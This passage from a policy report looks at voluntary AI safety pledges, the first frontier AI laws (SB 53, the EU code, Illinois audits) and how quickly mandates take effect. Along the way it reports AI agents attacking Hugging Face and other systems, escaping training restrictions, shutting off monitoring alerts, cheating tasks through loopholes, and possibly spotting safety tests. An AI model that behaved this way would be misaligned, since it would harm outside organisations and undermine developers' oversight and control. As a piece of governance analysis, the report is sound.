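| December 2025 | 12 | 60% |

At most 11 companies met the deadline, and xAI's framework was still a draft. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named seven that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its own devices. Nvidia published a framework later in 2025, but METR still listed the other six as missing one that December.

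Adoption therefore did not follow a logistic curve. Such a curve, drawn through the first and third rows of the table, would have reached about 17 companies by December 2025. The jump before the summit and the standstill after it suggest that the deadline prompted much of the adoption, and that companies that missed it faced little pressure to catch up. By contrast, all 20 carmakers kept their 2016 braking pledge, which set a percentage and a test that outsiders could check, though they had seven years to do it.

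Some important developers never signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the 20 signatories, and neither had published a framework by June 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Chinese companies have signed a separate safety commitment organised by a national industry alliance, as World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) notes, and they also face binding Chinese rules. Outsiders have little to check when a company hasn't published a framework, though it may still take precautions.

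### What did the frameworks promise?

By December 2025, 60% of the Seoul signatories had published a framework, but only 30% had set conditions for halting both the development and the deployment of a model, as they had promised. METR compared the 12 published frameworks and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42.

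Even those conditions were hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept them.

### Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

The White House had obtained an earlier set of eight commitments from AI companies in 2023, including promises to test their models, protect model weights and pay outsiders who found flaws. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined the following year.

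*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, using public evidence from the company up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023.

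The scores varied most by type of commitment. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps sell the models. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public safety information with the government. Marking AI-generated images and audio had the highest average score, at 92%, though partly because companies that made neither received full credit.

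A company could have good security without disclosing it, so the low scores may reflect secrecy more than neglect. The scoring also involved judgement, since the two researchers who graded each company initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers. More importantly, nobody scored the companies before they signed, so the study can't show how much of the promised conduct visible in 2024 was caused by the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges require companies to report what they changed as a result.

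### Transparency rose, then fell

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to measuring change because researchers from Stanford and other universities have run it three times. They check how much developers disclose on 100 points, such as training data, computing power and risk testing.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | How researchers gathered the information | Criteria |
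|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | Searched public sources | Original |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Companies submitted reports | Original |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from 7 companies, own search for 6 | Revised, some harder |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the eight companies scored in both of the index's first two editions gained an average of 19 points. Much of the gain came from a new method that let companies earn points by supplying information they had never published. This information, which accounted for almost 17 points per company on average, was also new to the public. Asking companies for it and publishing their scores seem to have led them to disclose more within a few months.

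The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret because the criteria were revised, and stricter criteria would lower the scores of companies that had changed nothing. Nine companies were in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and seven of them scored lower. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6. If the revised criteria had been the only cause, the losses would probably have been more even.

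Other signs point to a real decline. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, although the researchers also contacted more companies (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

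### Company safety grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index covers conduct as well as disclosure. In the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a company survey. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Seven of the eight companies that were also in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) scored lower than they had in December, while Meta improved. The average fell from 1.56 to 1.39 on a scale where a C is 2. Most of the drop came from xAI and DeepSeek, which each lost more than half a point. The top three companies' scores barely changed, so the gap between them and the rest grew.

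The comparison covers only half a year, during which the institute changed its test by adding indicators for military use and major safety incidents. One expert also joined the panel. The experts choose their own weights within each of the six areas they grade. The institute campaigns for stricter controls on AI, although the panel members set the grades. The evidence ends on 3 June, before the summer's incidents and the pauses that followed.

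### Pledges that companies took back

A company can rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Many of the changes may be improvements, since testing methods have changed a lot since then. But in version 3.0, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

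The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. That brings the total to four of the six companies whose frameworks had set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

A serious argument for Anthropic's change is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies may take the lead, leaving the world no safer. But the condition removes the pledge when several companies are close together and each has a reason to hurry, which is when the pledge would matter most. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said they supported having the option to slow or pause development, but only if other well-funded developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms that everyone could verify.

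### The pauses and the accord

OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily paused some work soon after security incidents involving their models. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training in September, OpenAI paused other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or use that gave them access to tools.

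No law required these pauses, and no law could have produced them as quickly. But they were much narrower than the pause Anthropic had once promised. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and each was responding to an incident, whereas the original pledges were meant to apply before any harm occurred. OpenAI was also under legal pressure because California's attorney general had announced an investigation.

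Both companies also promised to let outside evaluators work in-house with access similar to an employee's. If they follow through, outsiders could start examining frontier developers more than a year before Illinois's mandatory audits begin. The companies would still choose the evaluators and could end the arrangement.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team oversee those controls, commission independent assessments, and report the results to a board committee. Companies face no penalty for failing to do so. The commitments do not seem to go much further than what leading developers had already promised, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. They would be a bigger change for xAI, since the Future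 of Life Institute had found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and these meetings may matter more than the commitments. Competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law, and a lawsuit already accuses four developers of doing so. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the government would need to grant a narrow antitrust waiver. If the accord serves as that waiver, companies could jointly make the pause they say they are unwilling to make alone. But the accord includes no Chinese or European developer.

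### Can reputation do the work of a law?

Supporters of voluntary action can point to its speed. Anthropic published a framework 27 months before California's requirement to have one took effect. OpenAI announced its first pause about five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, while California's proposals to close the gaps in SB 53 were still not law in December.

Customers can also put pressure on developers. The three highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which may ask more questions than consumers do. Independent tests help those customers compare models. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker whose measures include how often models cheat on a task by exploiting a loophole. The rate ranged from 0.8% for an OpenAI model to 62.8% for one of Google's, according to iAfrica's *New Independent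 Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan's co-founder hopes such figures will start a "race to the top".

Staff may also have influence, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a competitor. There is little systematic evidence of this influence, and it depends on people being free to speak. The Future of Life Institute criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that bars a former employee from disparaging the company.

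Max Tegmark, the institute's president, argues in an interview reproduced by Magzter that companies without regulation are instead in a race to the bottom, because they lack incentives to put safety first. The weakened pause pledges fit his argument well. The transparency scores fit it less well, because a strong race in either direction should push companies towards similar scores, but the 2025 scores ranged from 14 to 95. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mostly on how much each company cares about it.

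The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid embarrassment but gain little from being the best. Concern for reputation therefore seems able to get prominent companies to adopt easy, visible practices, such as publishing a framework. It has done much less to hold them to demanding promises, and it has had little effect on companies such as Mistral, which signed the Seoul commitments but still had no full framework two years later.

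### Acting early because a law may be coming

This evidence doesn't show what companies would have done without regulation. Governments organised both the Seoul and the White House commitments, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act at the time. The White House companies said they intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they expected a law from the start.

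The threat of a law may also have widened safety testing. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and the White House began to consider reviewing the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June was voluntary, but CSIS reports that in the same period Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal centre test their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic already did. The Future of Life Institute also notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

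If even a few companies published frameworks only because they expected a law, voluntary adoption was lower than it appears. Suppose this was true of three of the 12 companies with frameworks in December 2025. Without the prospect of a law, 45% of the 20 signatories would have had frameworks rather than 60%, and a mandate that brought in all 20 would have added 55 percentage points rather than 40. Nobody knows how many companies did this, and the companies themselves may not be able to separate their reasons.

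A coming law can also make companies promise less. Because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, an ambitious pledge now carries a legal risk as well as a commercial one. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge the month after that requirement took effect, but the law was probably a minor reason at most, because the condition Anthropic put in its place concerns competitors.

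## What changed when the first frontier AI laws applied?

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and California's SB 53 since January 2026. Developers quickly produced new documents in response. The laws also led to some new disclosures, though much of that information goes only to officials. Safety work that a developer took on because of either law is harder to find. The clearest changes in conduct followed the attack on Hugging Face. California is now suing OpenAI over that attack under older laws.

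The table separates the three kinds of change. The last column is a judgement based mainly on timing and on what the companies said.

| Date | Change | Kind | Likely main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a compliance framework | Document | SB 53 |
| From January 2026 | Large developers owe California regular summaries of risks from internal use | Disclosure, confidential | SB 53 |
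| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a governance framework | Document | Laws in three states |
| From July 2026 | OpenAI isolates its tests better and strengthens controls on agents | Safety work | The attack |
| August and September 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training | Safety work | Security incidents |
| September 2026 | OpenAI promises to disclose more incidents | Disclosure, voluntary | The attack |
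| By November 2026 | OpenAI tells the attorney general about more than 80 losses of control | Disclosure | A state investigation |

### New frameworks from Anthropic and OpenAI

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, follow it and review it every year. Anthropic published its framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before the duty began. It had some reason to wait, because eight days earlier President Trump had issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as CSIS describes. But publishing a document takes a developer very little effort, and Anthropic had already endorsed SB 53.

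Anthropic's compliance framework explains how the company tests its models for dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for the risk that they sabotage work or escape control. It also covers how the company protects model weights and responds to safety incidents. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that much of this evolved from practices Anthropic had followed for years. It mentions no test or safeguard that the company introduced because of the law.

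Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, separate from its SB 53 compliance framework, and argued that the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their commitments. Two months later, it dropped the policy's pause pledge. It did so openly, so the change did not strictly contradict its argument. But SB 53 binds a company only to its compliance framework, so a developer can keep its most ambitious promises in another document and change them whenever it likes.

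OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, OpenAI designed the framework to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws did not yet bind OpenAI, because New York's duties had not begun and Illinois's governor had not signed SB 315. Preparing one document for all three states makes sense for a company that operates in each of them.

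This is good evidence that state laws influence what developers write, but weaker evidence about how they act. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two months later. The company then admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

SB 53 probably added very little to the number of developers with a framework. In May 2026, CSIS found models above the law's computing threshold at only two companies, OpenAI and xAI. Both had published frameworks before the law applied, as had Anthropic. The Seoul signatories that never published a framework are mostly smaller or based abroad, and the law may not cover some of them.

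The gain could grow as more models exceed the threshold. Mondaq cites a projection that about 30 will do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some will presumably come from developers that have never published a framework, and SB 53 would require those with enough revenue to publish one.

### What California now learns from developers

Before releasing a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report on the model's abilities, limitations and safety assessment results. Anthropic and several competitors were already publishing similar reports, called system cards. Requiring them is still useful because a company that skips the report for an awkward release now risks a penalty.

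The summaries of internal risks are a bigger change. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. They must do this every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company on the standard schedule would have sent three summaries by the end of September 2026.

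These summaries cover the kind of risk that led to the Hugging Face attack, which began inside a company rather than with a released product. Because they are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's summaries described the weaknesses in its monitoring. If they did, the state had a warning before the attack and did not prevent it. If they didn't, the duty had not brought the most relevant risk to the state's attention.

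California wasn't fully ready either. In February 2026 it had still not released its official reporting system, and companies had to use contact details on a website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. SB 53 also gives companies 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but doesn't define "discover". Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, said in February that it was too soon to judge its effectiveness (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)), though he argued that companies' opposition showed it was "actually doing something". Opposition is weak evidence of that, since OpenAI opposed SB 53 and later endorsed Illinois's stricter law.

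When SB 53 passed, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment suggested a more useful test in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, which called the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". By that standard, the law succeeds if officials learn things about AI risks that they would not otherwise have known.

Carnegie's longer review of November 2026, *Trust but Verify*, with Singer as lead writer, defends this approach. It argues that acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves the public exposed, so a law that collects evidence is a reasonable start. But it also lists what California still has to do, including making sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, which was one of the law's main purposes. The contributors are well informed, but some are close to the subject. One has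 since joined the state office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

Some of the most informative disclosures came through other routes. OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this was more than the company had made public or outside researchers had found. OpenAI counted these events itself, and many of them may have harmed nobody. The attorney general had been investigating since August and had served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

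Securities law also required Anthropic to describe its risks to investors before selling shares to the public. The company told them that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Companies describe such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is not a forecast, but it is blunter than the warnings in most safety frameworks.

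OpenAI also promised on 16 September to disclose incidents "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Until then, OpenAI and other developers had often revealed escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after outside researchers found them.

### Has anyone checked compliance with SB 53?

Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the law gave the state no systematic way to verify compliance. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is roughly what has happened so far. In August 2026, the chair of the legislative committee examining the Hugging Face attack still found it unclear whether any developer was complying.

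The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking. The company denied breaking the law and said those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The Midas Project made further allegations against OpenAI in September.

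The February dispute is about how to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so an ambiguous sentence in the framework becomes an ambiguous legal duty. A developer can usually find a reading of a vague framework under which it complied, so writing precisely makes it easier to accuse. Stelling and colleagues had already found many of these frameworks too vague for outsiders to judge, and SB 53 gives companies little reason to make them clearer.

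Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project can publish its allegations but can't ask a court to decide them under that law. Employees are better placed to find violations, and SB 53 protects those who report serious risks. However, the state now accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from raising safety concerns. If OpenAI was still doing this after January 2026, the new protections did not work as the legislature intended.

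### What is California suing OpenAI for?

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Press accounts mention public nuisance and unfair business practices. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws:

- section 17200 and the sections following it in the Business and Professions Code, known as the Unfair Competition Law
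- section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorised officials act to end a public nuisance

It does not cite SB 53.

Under the first law, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Under the second, the state argues that unsafe testing endangers a considerable number of people and that this danger outweighs the tests' social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on either claim.

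The older laws seem to fit the facts better than SB 53. The state's emergency office had concluded that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, but SB 53 covers that only if those policies are part of the company's compliance framework. The Unfair Competition Law applies to misleading statements about safety wherever a company makes them.

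The penalties also differ. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it has named as defendants. Together they would pay $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by both, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from unlawful conduct.

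A court order could matter more than the money. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI develop and test its models safely, whereas SB 53 lets each developer decide how to do that. An order could therefore go further than SB 53, though it would bind only OpenAI and could take years to win.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The first point has some force, since Anthropic and Meta have also said their models broke into places they shouldn't have. That is a good argument for a rule covering every developer, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

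The state disputes how open OpenAI has been, saying the company answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also objects that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models during experiments. That complaint is weaker on its own, because testers often have to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI tested such models in an environment they could escape from and missed signs that they had escaped.

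California could have brought much the same case without SB 53, so the lawsuit is weak evidence that the new law changed anything. It does show how quickly a government can act with existing powers, since Bonta sued four months after the attack. The state also had financial reasons to go easy on the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that investment in AI companies, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, had helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Other developers may now take the threat of enforcement more seriously.

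Private groups have also used the Unfair Competition Law, because SB 53 does not let them sue developers for violating it. In November, four organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a court order. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property.

### Europe's code and its first requests

In the EU, a developer of general-purpose models can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. Its refusal does not breach the act, but Meta must still comply and find another way to show that it does.

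Whether a developer signed the code is a poor indicator of how careful it is. Mistral signed but still had no full public safety framework in mid-2026. It may have given the AI Office one privately, because the code requires developers of the most capable models to submit a framework to the office but doesn't always require them to publish it. As in California, officials may know much more than the public about what has changed.

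The European Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. The AI Office sent its first requests for information within the next four weeks. Accounts differ on whether it sent them on 24 or 29 August and on how binding they were, which matters because the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a formal request but not for ignoring an informal letter.

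The office also sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data a year after the duty to do so began. This is the best sign so far that a duty without enforcement leaves gaps in compliance. Companies don't need new technology to write a summary, so a lack of technology can't explain the delay.

But the number doesn't show what share of companies complied, because that depends on how many the duty covers. Thirty missing summaries would mean that three quarters of the companies had failed to publish if the duty covers 40, but only a tenth if it covers 300. Some of the companies may also have had more time, because the deadline for models released before August 2025 is August 2027. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law. The duty also applies to many developers outside the frontier, and the summaries mainly help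 copyright holders and others who want to know what went into a model, so a company could publish an excellent one and still test its models badly.

The count shows that the AI Office looked for companies that had not complied, which New York City cannot easily do for its hiring audits.

### Did legislators only copy what companies already did?

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" became law. All nine texts include a safety framework, risk assessment, measures to reduce risk and some form of publication. Legislators dropped the more contested ideas, such as SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

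Supporters of SB 53 say much the same. Anthropic praised it for formalising "achievable transparency practices that responsible labs already voluntarily follow". If that is right, SB 53 should change little at companies that already followed these practices.

CSIS's finding rests on only four decided cases, which are too few to establish a pattern. Of the six bills, three have become law, the governor of California vetoed one, and two were still pending in June 2026. Illinois's law also does not fit the finding well, because its compulsory audits went beyond industry practice and the bill still passed the Illinois House unanimously.

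Companies also helped shape the texts that CSIS compares. Anthropic published its proposal to inform legislators while they were debating the main bills. So the similarity between the laws and industry practice partly results from lobbying. It may also reflect companies moving towards rules they expected, as OpenAI did with its framework for the three states. If so, the laws affected practice before they applied, and comparing them with industry practice on the day they passed would miss that effect.

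The pattern may already be weakening in California. By September 2026, the state had enacted SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law requires the developers covered by SB 53 to be audited. But according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the experts who advised the governor in November went further and recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards. They evidently thought company-written frameworks were not enough.

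### Safety work after the attack

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was putting stronger controls on its agents, testing them in more isolated environments and spending much more on stopping misbehaviour quickly. It also began a wider review of what its models had done and notified the organisations affected. Together with the training pauses, these are the most substantial changes in safety practice since the laws took effect, but OpenAI presented them as a response to the attack.

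The attack came more than six months after SB 53 began to apply and almost a year after the EU's duties did. One failure can't show that the laws had no effect, since there might have been more or worse attacks without them. But the agents exploited weaknesses in containment and monitoring, which a careful assessment of internal risks should have examined. At OpenAI, at least, protection was still inadequate after several months under both laws.

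Broader measures don't show an improvement either. The Future of Life Institute's average safety grade fell over the period when SB 53 took effect, although the institute also changed its test.

OpenAI's new controls have not solved the problem. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. If that holds generally, developers have to do more safety work each year just to stay as safe as they were, and a law could increase that work without reducing the number of incidents.

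## How fast could each kind of AI mandate work?

A law that requires AI developers to report incidents could change how a leading developer works within about one to three years of the bill's introduction. Compulsory safety evaluations would probably take two to six years, and compulsory audits three to seven. Developers that start with little safety work would take longer in each case. These estimates are rough and based partly on other industries, which differ from AI in important ways.

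### How AI differs from cars and hospitals

Frontier AI has so few developers that a regulator could identify every one. Only 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments, whereas a single American freight railroad had to coordinate its train control system with 260 others. A developer that runs its models on its own servers can change a safeguard for every user at once, while new car features take about two decades to reach nearly every car on the road. Leading AI developers also release new models several times a year, while carmakers redesign a model every four or five years, so a duty that applies before each AI release starts to affect developers within months.

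One state's law can also reach most of the industry. Companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, so California's law in effect sets a national standard. Many leading developers already test their models and publish frameworks, so they would have less to change under a law that requires the same.

Openly released models are AI's closest equivalent to old cars that stay on the road after a new safety rule takes effect. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and run them, and a later law can't recall the copies. A mandate can change only the developer's future releases.

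Some developers are also beyond a state's reach. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped advancing, the rival would need about a year to catch up. Illinois's law allows about 18 months before audits begin. By then, foreign models may be more capable than the best American ones were when the governor signed the law.

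The biggest difference from past mandates is that AI safety is harder to measure. Regulators could state the limits for lead and car exhaust in grams, and any competent laboratory could check them. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues described methods for evaluating AI models as "nascent and ad hoc", with no common standard for measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. Few people are qualified to evaluate models, and the models keep changing while regulators write the tests. History is therefore a better guide to reporting duties, which need little measurement, than to compulsory evaluations.

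### Estimates for three mandates

For each mandate, the table divides the time from a bill's introduction to a change in conduct into five periods. All figures are this report's own estimates, in months. The leader is a developer that already has a safety framework, staff who test models and some monitoring. The laggard is a developer that has none of these but is large enough for the law to cover.

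| Period | Incident reporting | Safety evaluations | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the law | 9–12 | 9–18 | 9–24 |
| Writing the detailed rule | 0–3 | 6–24 | 6–12 |
| Lead time | 3–9 | 6–12 | 12–24 |
| First compliance, leader | 0–1 | 0–3 | 6–12 |
| First compliance, laggard | 1–6 | 3–12 | 6–18 |
| Changed conduct, leader | 3–12 | 3–12 | 6–12 |
| Changed conduct, laggard | 12–24 | 12–24 | 12–36 |
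| Total, leader | 15–37 | 24–69 | 39–84 |
| Total, laggard | 25–54 | 36–90 | 45–114 |

A reporting law has changed a developer's conduct when the developer finds and reports incidents that outsiders would have missed. An evaluation law has done so when a bad result delays a release or leads to stronger safeguards, and an audit law has done so when the developer fixes what the auditor found.

The first row assumes a single American state whose legislature wants the law. The minimum for all three mandates is SB 53's nine months. The upper limits for evaluations and audits are higher because legislators in California and New York removed outside checks from their bills. Other governments may take much longer, as the EU did when it needed 39 months for the AI Act. Bills in Congress would require audits, incident reports and evaluations before release, but none has become law, as Tam reports in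 *United States*. Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate, about five months after OpenAI agents breached its health portal. It gave no start date and published no draft bill, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

A reporting law can list the events it covers, so the agency has little left to write. For evaluations, the estimate is six months if the agency adopts tests already in use and 24 months if it develops new ones. Even 24 months may be too short, because some of the EU's standards for high-risk AI may arrive 47 months after the Commission requested them. Audit rules take less drafting because auditors can begin by checking a company against its own framework. Together, rule-writing and lead time for audits take 18 to 36 months. Illinois allowed about 18 months for both, and audits under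 Sarbanes-Oxley began a little over two years after Congress passed the law.

The last two periods depend on the company. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training within weeks of the 2026 incidents, so an able developer can move quickly when it has a strong reason. A legal duty is usually a weaker reason than a public hacking scandal, so the estimate for leaders is 3 to 12 months. Laggards have to build expertise first. In New York's hospitals, the share of sepsis patients who received all the early steps rose by only 11 percentage points in 27 months. In Gujarat, researchers measured lower pollution about two years after they reformed the audits.

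The totals also assume that the regulator checks compliance and that nobody postpones the start. If legislators extended the lead time for audits by 70%, roughly what they did with train control and the EU's high-risk duties, they would add 8 to 17 months. The low end of each total adds up all the shortest periods and the high end all the longest, so the extremes are less likely than the middle.

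SB 53 is an early test of the table's first column, which estimates that a leader would change its conduct 6 to 25 months after a reporting duty becomes law. Fourteen months after SB 53 became law, nobody outside the state government could easily tell whether it had produced a single report. That is still within the range, but it makes the lower end look optimistic. For Illinois's audits, counting from the start of 2028, the estimates imply that leaders would take until some point between early 2029 and early 2030 to fix what auditors find, and laggards until some point between mid-2029 and mid-2032.

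A mandate that works quickly may still add little at the leading companies, which already evaluate their models. The largest gains are likely to come from companies that take longest to change, such as the six Seoul signatories that still had no framework ten months after their deadline.

### How much can models change during the lead time?

The UK AI Security Institute in May 2026 and Anthropic in June both estimated that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every four months. Researchers measure length by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the trend continues, growth during a lead time is:

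G = 2^(L/d)

L is the lead time and d is the doubling time, both in months. An 18-month lead time and a four-month doubling time give 4.5 doublings, or growth of about 23 times. The table applies the formula to four laws and shows how much the result depends on the doubling time.

| Law | Lead time | Growth if d is 4 months | Growth if d is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
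| New York RAISE Act | 9 months | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| Illinois audits | about 18 months | 23 times | 5.9 times |

Suppose the best model can handle tasks that take a person one hour, and a regulator writes a hacking test whose hardest task takes a person eight hours. After 18 months at the faster rate, the best model could handle tasks that take a person about 23 hours and would probably complete most of the test. The result would still show that the model can hack, but not how well, or which of two strong models was more dangerous.

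Task length is measured mostly on software tasks, at a chosen success rate that is often only 50%, so a model that can complete tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous. The measure doesn't show whether a model can run a laboratory experiment or will obey its developer. A test of safeguards, such as whether a model refuses to help make a weapon, could stay useful for longer, though a more capable model may be better at recognising it as a test. Many audit questions, such as who can stop a release, hardly go out of date.

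These calculations are therefore a reason to keep test questions out of statutes, but not a reason to avoid long lead times for every duty. A law could name the danger and require developers to use a test that the regulator has revised in the past six months. At the faster rate, task length would then grow by a factor of no more than about 2.8 between revision and use.

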